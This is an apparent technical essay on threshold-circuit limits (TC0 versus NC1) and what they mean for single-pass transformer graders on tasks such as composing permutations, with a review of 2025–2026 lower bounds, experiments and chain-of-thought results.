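Even very shallow threshold circuits are hard to analyze. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) studies circuits with two layers of gates, where each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The paper proves that for every ε > 0 some function needs at least n^(2.5−ε) gates. The previous best lower bound, n^(2−ε), was about a decade old.

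Their proof uses Williams's method, in which an algorithm that analyses a type of circuit slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs yields a lower bound against that type. If the circuits could compute everything in a certain large class, they could describe long computations compactly enough for the fast algorithm to check them in less time than diagonalization allows. The new algorithm estimates how often two such circuits give different outputs, in about 2^(n − n^a) steps for some small a > 0.

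The hard function is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) with instant answers to questions in NP, so it is far harder than anything in NC1. For functions in P, the best lower bound that Chen and colleagues cite is n^(1.5−ε) gates. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, proves a lower bound on wires of n³ divided by a power of log n, again for a problem in E^NP. Two layers of threshold gates might therefore still be enough for all of E^NP if the number of gates can grow like n³. By comparison, the circuits that simulate a 96-layer transformer have more than 800 layers.

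### The results of autumn 2026

AI systems proved more about computation in October and November 2026 than researchers had in decades, but little of it concerns the four tasks.

Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent need size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which is more than any polynomial. As Computational Complexity explains, this does not imply even the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Composing permutations amounts to multiplying matrices, which small algebraic circuits can do, so the theorem does not restrict that task. The proof's method is more encouraging because, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, it ends in a diagonalization, which should let it avoid the natural-proofs barrier.

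OpenAI's theorem that L = RL = BPL shows that randomness can be removed from logarithmic-memory algorithms. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI followed it with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. None of the classes the theorem merges is TC0, NC1, NL or P. Undirected connectivity remains L-complete.

Element distinctness is the problem of deciding whether any two items in a list are equal. It arose in OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026) reports that Or Zamir, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, noticed on 25 November that an intermediate step implies a lower bound for ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026)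 proves in Lean the translation to ordinary circuits. Circuits of two-input gates need at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates to solve the problem, for some η > 0 that the proof does not specify. The best earlier lower bound for any explicit function was about 3.1n gates.

The new bound for element distinctness does not separate TC0 from NC1, although magnification needs only slightly superlinear bounds. Element distinctness is in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs at once. The five boxes have linear-size circuits of two-input gates, which multiply neighbours in pairs, so any superlinear bound for them must use the restriction to constant depth. The new bound holds at every depth, so the same argument cannot work for the five boxes.

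The matrix result has a similar limitation. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that it applies to arithmetic circuits and that no Boolean version exists. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had never considered that anyone would prove such a lower bound, so expert opinion is currently a poor guide to which lower bounds are out of reach.

### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests

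Like TC0 ≠ NC1, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held belief that a problem is hard, and it was false. Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. TC0 ≠ NC1 must be assessed separately because P ≠ NP is not known to imply it.

Gasarch, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), distinguishes two reasons to believe that a problem is hard: many people have failed to solve it, and a solution would also solve every other problem in a large class. Both reasons support P ≠ NP. The 3SUM conjecture, that no algorithm can find three numbers with sum zero in a list of n numbers in much less than n² steps, rested mainly on failed attempts. Both reasons also support TC0 ≠ NC1. The second applies because a constant-depth circuit family for five boxes would yield one for every problem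 in NC1.

In another respect, TC0 ≠ NC1 resembles the refuted hypothesis more than it resembles P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerned an exact growth rate, which the new algorithm beats by a small margin. Ignoring constants, the algorithm divides the exponent by √(log n)/log log n, which is about 1 for a million variables. The gap between TC0 and NC1 is also narrow. Threshold circuits can already multiply a list of permutations in about log n/log log n rounds, so TC0 = NC1 would only require reducing this slowly growing number of rounds to a constant.

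Researchers have also underestimated small classes before. Division turned out to be in TC0, and Barrington's theorem refuted the conjecture that bounded-width branching programs cannot compute majority. But TC0 = NC1 would be a bigger surprise, because it would compress threshold circuits of every constant depth to a single depth. By the block argument, it would also give the five-box problem threshold circuits of constant depth and almost linear size. TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore remains a reasonable assumption, though a less secure one than TC0 ≠ P.

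A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would also do more damage here than the refutation did to results based on the hypothesis, because it would show that the limit on tracking five boxes is false. The refutation only removed the proofs of those results, and Computational Complexity notes that they may still be true.

### Which limits would survive a collapse

The table shows what would happen if TC0 equalled one of the larger classes but none above it. "Stands" means that one-pass graders would still fail at infinitely many input lengths, and "lost" means that some padded transformer could do the task.

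| Claim-only check | TC0 = NC1 | TC0 = L | TC0 = NL | TC0 = P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five items | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Evaluating Boolean formulas | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Composing permutations of n items | stands | lost | lost | lost |
| Undirected connectivity | stands | lost | lost | lost |
| Directed connectivity | stands | stands | lost | lost |
| Following programs with polynomial time and memory | stands | stands | stands | lost |

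As long as TC0 ≠ NC1, every limit in the table would hold even if larger classes turned out to be equal, such as L = NL. The limits on programs whose running time may be exponential in the length of their text don't depend on any unproven assumption, so they would hold even if TC0 = P.

### Limits on transformers that need no conjecture

Transformers are much more restricted than threshold circuits, and researchers have used this to prove some limits without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. Svete and colleagues found that transformers with constant precision can compute only functions in AC0, even with padding, and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Each of the four tasks includes parity as a special case. A log can consist of swaps, a formula can express "an odd number of these bits are 1", a graph can have two rails that cross wherever a bit is 1, and a program can repeatedly flip a variable. A model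 that uses the same number format at every input length therefore provably fails at all four tasks on long enough inputs. With 16-bit numbers, though, this limit may have no effect at ordinary lengths.

Another set of results concerns width. Suppose a text lists which room each of n shelves stands in, then which shelf each of n boxes is on, and finally claims that box x is in room y. A one-layer transformer gives its verdict at the last position. Each attention head there adds up contributions from the two lists, and the contribution from the list of shelves cannot depend on where the box is. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, the last position receives at most

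$$H(d+1)p$$

bits about the shelves. (The extra number is the total attention weight.) The box could be on any shelf, so these bits must settle, for every shelf, whether it is in room y. There are 2^n possible patterns, so the layer needs at least n bits. A layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision has 132,096, so it must fail on some list of 132,097 shelves. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou published this kind of argument in 2024 for a model that has to name the room, which takes about n log₂ n bits. The same layer then reaches its limit at around 10,000 shelves.

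The argument fails with a second layer, because the positions that list the boxes can first gather information about the shelves. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) overcame this problem for models whose positions attend only to earlier ones. They prove that, for every fixed L, an L-layer model needs a width that grows like some power of n to follow L lookups in a row, each through its own table in the input. A far narrower model can do this with one more layer.

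A trained model has a fixed width, so it cannot do this at every length, whatever the relation between TC0 and the larger classes. The task is in AC0, because the number of lookups is fixed. The theorem therefore shows a limitation of narrow transformers that does not apply to threshold circuits. It does not cover the five boxes, where each table has only five entries. The bound is also too weak to matter in practice for a 96-layer model, because the exponent of n is 2^(−4L), which is almost zero at L = 96.

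## Testing a one-pass grader on these tasks

The limits in the previous sections apply only to inputs that are long enough, and most of them don't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. Anyone who wants to use that model as a grader has to measure that length. The measurement can mislead, because a model can score well without tracking anything or fail for reasons unrelated to these limits.

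### Designing the test

A good test item is a random word over A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. The tester draws n elements independently and uniformly from the group and asks for their product. All 60 products are equally likely, so a guess is right 1.7 per cent of the time, or on three or four items out of 200. Memorised answers don't help, because there are about 4 × 10^35 words of length 20.

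The same test on a solvable group of the same size serves as a control. He and colleagues use two such groups: the integers modulo 60, where the "product" is a sum, and the group that combines the even permutations of four items with a counter modulo 5. Both have as many symbols as A5 and the same chance of a correct guess, but their word problems are in TC0. If a model also fails on the controls, its failure on A5 can be explained without the circuit bound. *Tasklets* (2026), a collection of small tests for language model architectures, pairs A5 words of 128 elements with running sums modulo 10. A guess is right one time in 10 on the sums, compared with one in 60 on A5, so the raw scores are harder to compare.

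The test should begin with single elements, to check that the model can read the notation, and continue past the lengths in the model's training data. A model that has learned a method should stay accurate on at least some of these longer inputs.

A grader judges whether a claimed product is right instead of naming the product. If half the claims are right, guessing scores 50 per cent, but a model can score higher without computing the product if the wrong claims are easy to rule out. Suppose the tester uses all 120 permutations of five items and picks wrong claims at random. A model that only compares parities rejects about half of the wrong claims, so it scores about 75 per cent. On the second control group, counting narrows the product down to four candidates. A model that stops there names the right product only a quarter of the time, yet it would judge about 97 per cent of claims correctly.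 Wrong claims should therefore match the right product on everything that can be determined by counting. In A5, counting gives no information about the product, so wrong claims can be picked at random.

### The ceiling of a task

A task can lie outside TC0 although a constant-depth circuit gets almost every typical input right, as with logs that rarely contain more than three real moves. To say what a test score means, one needs a bound on average accuracy. He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth threshold circuit can reach on a given distribution of inputs:

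$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x,\,r}\big[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\big].$$

Here C ranges over circuits of depth at most d and size at most n^s, x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and r is any random bits the circuit uses. We have to fix d and s before choosing n. Otherwise the ceiling would be 1 at every length, because a large enough circuit can store all the answers.

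For a log-precision transformer, d and s depend only on the model. The bound still applies if the model runs a fixed number of passes, for example to write out a short answer. He and colleagues apply the bound to Jev, a one-pass model from 2026 that returns a probability for each possible answer. Jev's intended jobs, such as classification and routing, probably have a ceiling of 1, but on long random words of A5 it could do no better than chance.

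| Group | Elements | Guessing rate | Ceiling on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| integers modulo 60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| even permutations of four items with a counter modulo 5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5, all permutations of five items | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5, even permutations of five items | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The last two ceilings are accurate to within an error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The ceiling for S5 is twice its guessing rate because the grader can compute the parity of the product, which leaves only 60 candidates to guess from.

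Nothing leaks in A5, and the proof uses a way of disguising words. Given a word g₁, …, gₙ, draw random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with

$$h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

Neighbouring h's cancel in the product, so if the original product is y, the disguised one is h₀⁻¹ y hₙ. Multiplying by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right recovers y. The disguise of any word is uniformly random, so a circuit that is right on 99 per cent of random words is right on 99 per cent of the disguises of any given word. Taking the majority answer over many disguises therefore gives the right answer on every input. Disguising takes only table lookups, all in parallel, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

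When a circuit barely beats guessing, some wrong answer might come up more often than the right one. He and colleagues therefore compare the tally of recovered answers with the circuit's known pattern of errors. Because h₀ is random, errors that differ only by a renumbering within the group are equally frequent. If two different answers fitted the tally equally well, the error pattern would be unchanged by multiplying by some fixed element, by any renumbering of that element, or by any product of these. In A5 such products cover the whole group, so the pattern would be flat and the circuit would only be guessing. In S5 they may cover only the even permutations, so a circuit could beat guessing by computing only the answer's parity.

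These upper bounds for A5 and S5 depend on an assumption by He and colleagues that every TC0 circuit family for the A5 word problem, even a nonuniform one, fails at all sufficiently large lengths. The usual conjecture for nonuniform circuits gives the same bounds, but only at infinitely many lengths. The ceilings of 1 for the solvable groups and the parity method for S5 need no assumption.

The bound for A5 builds on a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola, which also applies to grading. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a constant-depth circuit can hardly distinguish random words with a given product from random words in general. A one-pass grader would therefore score close to 50 per cent on a balanced set of right and wrong claims about random words of A5, at infinitely many word lengths.

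### What small transformers reach

He and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers on all four groups. Some learned to write a chain (the running product after each element) before answering. On A5, these models had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random symbols or a fixed text, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, around the ceiling of 0.0167. After reinforcement learning at length 32, accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and at most 0.019 without it.

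The drop matches the theory, but models trained on the solvable groups also dropped to guessing, although their ceiling is 1. A model that has learned to read its answer off a chain fails without one, whatever the task. Models trained without a chain are better evidence of what a single pass can do.

For these tasks, He and colleagues trained a separate model at each length and gave it the correct running product as a target at every position, so neither unfamiliar lengths nor a lack of feedback explains the models' failures. On A5, two-layer models collapsed at length 16 and four-layer models at length 64, where eight-layer models still reached 0.886. Two-layer models kept the running product at least 90 per cent accurate for about the first 8 elements of a word, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110. The first two figures hardly changed when the words became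 longer. The eight-layer figure may be too low because the longest words in this comparison had 128 elements.

At length 128, models without a chain still solved the task for the integers modulo 60. For the other control group, they picked out the right set of four candidates at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which confirms that they counted and guessed the rest.

Training on the final answer alone would have given a misleading result, because models trained that way stayed at the guessing rate on every group, including on sums of eight integers modulo 60. Results also depend partly on chance. At length 32, six of eight training runs on S5 learned the parity and scored about 1/60, while the other two stayed near 1/120. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence about what a model of that size can learn.

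### The same words in plain language

He and colleagues also gave the test to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt describes an object with 60 possible orientations and lists the rotations to apply. It states the result of each rotation from every orientation, so the model needs no knowledge of group theory. They tested 200 sequences of rotations at each length, and the models could think for at most 2,048 tokens before answering. The table shows the largest model's accuracy with its own chain of thought and with filler of the same length in its place.

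| Group | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| integers modulo 60 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| even permutations of four items with a counter modulo 5 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

On A5, no model exceeded 0.030 with filler or with no chain at all, and chains shorter than 512 tokens did not help. Results were similar on the two control groups, although He and colleagues had expected filler to do almost no harm there. The models worked through the rotations one at a time in every group and did not use the shortcut that the solvable groups allow. Their failure without a chain is therefore not evidence of a circuit limit. Replacing the chain with filler also lowered the largest model's accuracy on a counting task, by 2 points at length 4 and 80 at length 16, although counting is in TC0.

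### Trees on which order matters

Models can also learn a shortcut that scores fairly well. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, study software that estimates what a student has mastered. They treat a concept as mastered once the student has mastered most of its prerequisites, which have prerequisites of their own. This gives a tree in which each node takes the majority value of the three nodes below it, and the leaves are 0 or 1.

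The value of the root depends on the order of the leaves. The nine leaves 110 110 000 give the majorities 1, 1 and 0, so the root is 1. Reordered as 111 100 000, the same leaves give 1, 0 and 0, so the root is 0. The task is as hard as evaluating balanced Boolean formulas, because the majority of a, b and 0 is a ∧ b, and the majority of a, b and 1 is a ∨ b.

Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on trees with random leaves and compared them with a small network that received only the number of ones. The last column shows results for a second training method, which marked the boundaries of every subtree and added each subtree's value as a target. All figures are percentages of root values predicted correctly.

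| Levels | Leaves | Transformer | Number of ones only | Transformer with subtree targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 99.36 |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 68.7 |

The transformer did no better than the network that had no access to the order of the leaves. To check whether the transformer used the order, Liu and colleagues shuffled the leaves of the test trees but kept the original answers. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, although the shuffling had destroyed much of the relevant information. Evaluating the shuffled trees exactly gave the original answer only 56 to 66 per cent of the time.

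With the subtree targets, the same architecture solved trees of three and four levels almost perfectly. Shuffling the leaves now lowered its score by 28 to 33 points, as expected if the model uses the tree. Marking the boundaries without adding the targets did not help. The original failure on these trees therefore came from training, not a lack of layers. At six levels the model failed even with the targets, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether it was too small or trained too briefly. They say their experiments do not show that transformers cannot do the task.

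### How many steps large models manage without writing

In 2025, models that answered without writing out their reasoning often managed fewer than four steps, even on easy tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without writing them down. R1, the version that reasons in writing, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could follow a finite-state machine. Their performance collapsed when a turn contained two actions instead of one, and largely recovered when they could reason first.

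Newer measurements on open models are similar. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to track four letters in four boxes through a list of swaps. When Qwen3-14B had to give only the final arrangement, it was right 58 per cent of the time with two swaps and 4 per cent with four or more, which is the guessing rate of 1/24. When it wrote down every state, it was right 99.7 per cent of the time even with 24 swaps. Twelve models could track the boxes reliably in writing, but none of them beat guessing on four or more swaps without writing out the states. Tracking four boxes is in TC0, so the circuit bound does not explain this failure.

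With five items, failure begins at even shorter lengths. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, without visible reasoning, correctly named the result of two permutations in only 3 of 100 cases. It usually gave the latest permutation as its answer. With written steps it was right in 96 of 100 cases, and at 64 permutations it still reached the right final state in 24 of 25. Multiplying two permutations takes a single table lookup, so no circuit bound is relevant at length two.

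On longer inputs, Lee's model wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation. At that rate, the 2,048 tokens allowed in He and colleagues' experiment would cover only eight or nine rotations. Accuracy with the chain may therefore have fallen between 4 and 16 rotations more because of the token limit than because the words were harder.

Large models do some useful computation before they output their first token. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It solved 45 per cent of them. Filler text before the answer, such as a row of numbers, worked like padding and raised this to 51 per cent.

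*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports accuracies of 68 to 95 per cent on the question sets MMLU and ARC when models could write at most 32 tokens. According to the paper, such a limit does not enforce a single pass, since 32 tokens take 32 passes. Any fixed number of passes still counts as constant depth in the theory, but on short inputs 32 tokens can hold several intermediate results. A strict test of a one-pass grader should read the verdict from the first token.

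StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, comes closest of these tests to predicting what code does. Its items are lists of assignments to variables, at four levels of difficulty:

- variables that keep their first value;
- variables that take new values;
- variables that change by a given amount, such as x = x + 5;
- variables that swap values with each other.

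Only the last level is outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1. Open models with 7 billion parameters had to pick the final values from five candidates. They were nearly perfect on the first level and about 90 per cent right on the second, but at chance on swaps of every length. Wording also made a large difference. Small models that scored close to the maximum in one format were close to guessing on the same items when the variables were named spreadsheet cells.

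The study also trained transformers directly on lists of up to 256 assignments. Models with one common method of encoding positions kept working on the easier levels up to about ten times that length, while those without position encoding degraded as soon as the lists exceeded 256 assignments. Neither kind fully learned the swaps, even at the lengths it was trained on.

To test how well a grader judges code, one can turn random words of A5 into Python programs that reassign p, q, r, s and t, as in the earlier reduction, and end each program with an assertion about p that is true in half of the programs. Programs that shuffle only p, q, r and s serve as a control, because checking them is in TC0. Running both sets with reasoning switched off and then on shows how much the grader depends on written steps. Both sets are much simpler than the code in a patch under review.

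### Reading the results

Accuracy that falls with length is the most obvious sign of trouble, but it has more than one explanation. If a model makes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

a case of a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive. At 99 per cent per step, this gives 69 steps. Small slips produce a steady decline like this even in a model that writes down every state. A shortage of layers looks different: accuracy stays high up to some length, collapses beyond it, and holds out longer in a deeper model, as in the A5 experiments by He and colleagues.

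To detect a model that only counts the steps, the tester shuffles the entries of a log and works out the new result. For long random words of A5, shuffling almost always changes the result. If the model's answers stay the same, it is ignoring the order, as the transformers did on the prerequisite trees. For a running total, the answer should stay the same because order doesn't affect the sum.

Scores should be reported separately for each length, because short cases can hide the failure. In Lee's test, a model with 0.8 billion parameters got 296 of 299 items right with one permutation and 2 of 299 with two. It could read a permutation and couldn't combine two, but the average score, about 50 per cent, would suggest that it tracks permutations half the time.

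The guessing rate is not always the right baseline either. Lee also had models track five people who swap rooms 1,000 times, and let the models reason before answering. Always answering that nobody moved placed an average of 1.4 of the five people correctly, which was better than three of the ten models. That answer was entirely right for one of the five test documents, because everyone in it happened to end up back where they started.

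Suppose a model correctly gives the product of 20 random elements of A5 in all of 299 trials. We can then be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy on such words is above 99 per cent. It cannot have guessed or memorised the answers, or found them by counting. A tester who uses the disguising trick on a log and takes the majority of several answers can also rely on the model for any log of 20 entries, including one written to make it fail.

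Passing at length 20 does not show that the model would succeed at length 40, since the small four-layer transformers tracked at most 30 elements. It might well succeed, though, because multiplying in pairs takes five rounds for 20 elements and only six for 40. The result also does not show that the model can check logs in a different notation. Nor is it evidence against TC0 ≠ NC1, which is compatible with a model being right at any particular length.

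A failure is just as easy to overinterpret. Lee warns that a bound on arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model errs on a finite one. The model may have misread the input, as in the shell game, or training may have led it to use a rule of thumb, as on the prerequisite trees and in the connectivity experiments. It may also have run out of output tokens. When Lee gave Claude Opus 5.5 lists of 32,000 tokens from StateBench's third level, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, it solved 17 of 30. All 13 failures hit the limit, so the score measured the limit and not the model's ability to track variables. GPT-6 Sol solved one of the same 30 and hit the limit only twice, so it did lose track of the variables, even though the task is in TC0.

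The circuit bound plausibly explains a model's failure on A5 if the model succeeds on the solvable-group controls at the same lengths and improves on A5 with more layers. The small transformers came close to this pattern, succeeding fully on the integers modulo 60 and partially on the other control. Even a perfect match would not rule out a constant-depth method that training did not find.

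## What a grader gains from more steps, more depth or a written trace

A grader that fails on one of these problems needs more steps that build on one another. The model can do these steps by writing tokens before its verdict or by running its layers more times, or something outside the model can do them.

### Writing before the verdict

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before its answer. Each token in it adds a full pass through the layers, and later passes can read that token. How much this helps depends on how fast the chain grows with the length n of the submission.

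A chain of about log n tokens is too short to help. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a model with such a chain stays within L, and Li and colleagues lowered the bound to TC0. Suppose the model picks each token from 1,024 symbols and writes c log₂ n of them. Only n^(10c) chains are then possible, so a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each chain, copies of the model's circuit test whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit returns that chain's verdict.

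With about n tokens, the model can run any fixed finite-state machine, so it can track the five boxes by writing one running product per token. For the log a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹ from the section on permutations, the chain is:

(1 2 3 4 5), (2 5 3), (1 5 2 4 3), (1 3 2 5 4), no.

The last product is not the identity, so the log changes the order of the boxes. A log of n entries takes n + 1 tokens. To write the product after entry t, the model needs its latest token, entry t of the log and a table of 14,400 products. It finds entry t by counting the tokens it has written and attending to the log position with that number. The proof uses a slightly more general layer normalization than most models have.

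If the chain's length can be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal let each token record one step of a Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Adding up the moves gives the machine's current position on the tape. The most recent token written at that position gives the cell's contents, which is the last-written-value lookup again. A run of t steps therefore takes t tokens. An ordinary computer can simulate a chain of polynomial length in polynomial time, so the model cannot solve problems outside P with such a chain.

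These results give a sufficient chain length for each of the four tasks:

| Claim-only check | Chain length known to be enough | What the chain records |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five items | n + 1 | the running product |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | proportional to n | the steps of a machine with a stack |
| Deciding graph connectivity | proportional to n² | a depth-first search |
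| Following a program | the number of Turing machine steps in the run | one change to the memory at a time |

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that connectivity needs fewer tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 lower bound for models in which each attention head reads a single position. Under that bound, these models need at least on the order of |E| log |V| tokens on graphs without cycles, where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of vertices. For 10,000 links and 1,000 vertices, that is roughly 100,000 tokens, up to a constant factor. Ordinary attention averages over many positions, so the bound may not apply to deployed models.

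Beyond length n, longer chains always add some power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove, for example, that chains of length n^2.01 solve problems that chains of length n² cannot. Their proof uses the fact that chains and Turing machines can simulate each other. If chains of length t^9 could do no more than chains of length t, then machines running for t^9 steps could do no more than machines running for t³ steps, which a classical theorem rules out. The proof then narrows the gap between the two chain lengths by adding blanks to the input, which makes a long chain short relative to the input. The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't identify any grading task that requires the extra tokens.

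In practice, models write chains of thought longer than n + 1 tokens, though the length can still grow linearly with n. When Lee had Claude Sonnet 5.5 track five people swapping rooms, it used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap. Each 1,000-swap document took it 136 seconds.

One wrong running product makes the later ones wrong too, unless another error cancels it. Qwen3.8-27B was nearly always right on up to 64 permutations, but Lee found that it wrote a fully correct chain in only 6 of 8 cases with 128 permutations and 1 of 4 with 256. A chain can also reach the token limit before it produces an answer, as Nemotron-3-Ultra's did at 32,768 tokens on every document with 1,000 swaps.

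A chain that lists every running product is a trace, so a second one-pass grader can check it. But He and colleagues note that a chain can supply the necessary steps without being faithful or readable, in which case the second grader cannot check it this way.

### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer can gain depth without writing anything, by running the same block of layers repeatedly. By the simulation theorem, a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each run, so a threshold circuit of logarithmic depth can simulate log n runs. TC1 is defined like TC0, except that the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

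Merrill and Sabharwal prove that looping about log n times lets a model with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC1. TC1 contains NC1, because a threshold gate can replace any two-input gate. It also contains NL, and therefore L, because repeated squaring decides directed connectivity in log n rounds of constant depth, and a constant-depth circuit can translate any other NL problem into connectivity. The model can therefore compose permutations, evaluate formulas and decide connectivity.

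Simulating programs that use polynomial time and memory is P-complete. If a model could do this with log n loops, all of P would lie inside TC1, and every polynomial-time computation could run in logarithmic time on enough parallel hardware. Most complexity theorists doubt this, even if the depth can grow as any fixed power of log n. A looped model can evaluate a circuit level by level, but the number of loops must then grow with the circuit's depth.

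The five boxes need no blanks. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a block of eight layers that runs any fixed finite-state machine when it is repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers. A log of 1,000 entries takes 89 layers, whereas the chain takes 1,001 sequential passes. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for 1,000 entries.

Trained models came close to this rate. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on random words of A5 and recorded the furthest position at which each model was at least 95 per cent accurate. In the best runs, about five extra layers doubled that length. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven elements. If these trends continued, words of 1,000 elements would require 32 layers at a width of 512, the width used when depth was varied, or a width of about 2^145 with six layers.

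Looping saves parameters but not computation. As *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out, the model still has to evaluate the block on every repetition. The number of loops also has to suit the input, since the connectivity models that looped too often predicted false connections.

Another design passes information from each token to the next as the model reads, so the depth grows with n itself. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) splits eight layers between an ordinary encoder and a recurrent decoder. On lists of 256 swaps of five items, eight times the training length, the model found the right final state 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.85 per cent without recurrence, about the rate of guessing. When it passed information on only after every fourth token, its accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100 to 19.6 per cent. With feedback after every token, the model can no longer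 process the whole submission in parallel.

Someone who buys access to a finished model usually can't change its depth, so their realistic options are a chain of thought or outside help.

### Why blanks and votes do not add depth

Blank tokens make the computation wider but not deeper, so a one-pass grader with polynomially many blanks stays in TC0. Blanks can still help a model learn a task inside TC0 that it otherwise fails to learn. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) found that two-layer models learned parity with blanks and appeared unable to learn it without them.

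Taking the majority of several one-pass verdicts doesn't help either. A circuit can compute even polynomially many verdicts in parallel and feed them into one threshold gate, which adds a single layer. If the verdicts involve random sampling and the vote is reliable enough, some fixed choice of random bits gives the right answer on every submission of a given length, and those bits can be wired into the circuit.

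In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to graph connectivity. The model must say which of two vertices is connected to a third, s, given that exactly one is. A single chain of polynomial length solves this problem. But if TC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does barely better than chance on some graphs.

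They also study a simplified model in which a chain is a series of lookups, each returning the neighbours of one vertex. On two separate paths of length 100, 99 lookups are enough to find which endpoint is connected to s. With 49 lookups or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half, and voting over more chains does not improve it.

Voting reduces independent mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But if every copy of a grader counts the entries of a log and ignores their order, all the copies make the same mistake, and voting doesn't correct it.

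### Moving the work outside the model

A submitter can do the sequential work for the grader by supplying a trace without gaps, but a one-pass grader may still misread the trace. If the grader has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting each correct line, it rejects about 63 per cent of valid 1,000-line traces. It accepts a trace with one bad line only if it misses that line, but a dishonest submitter may know which kind of line the grader tends to miss.

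The simplest remedy for code is to run it. The computer carries out as many steps as the program needs, and the grader only has to read the output. This shows what the code does only on the inputs tried, so a faulty patch will pass a test suite that omits the relevant input, as with the two 30-bit programs that differ on one input in a billion. Untrusted code also has to run where it can't do damage.

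A model can write a program to solve tasks that do not involve code. Lee gave GPT-6 Sol 30 lists of variable swaps and resets, each about 32,000 tokens long. It solved none of them by reasoning and 27 by writing a program.

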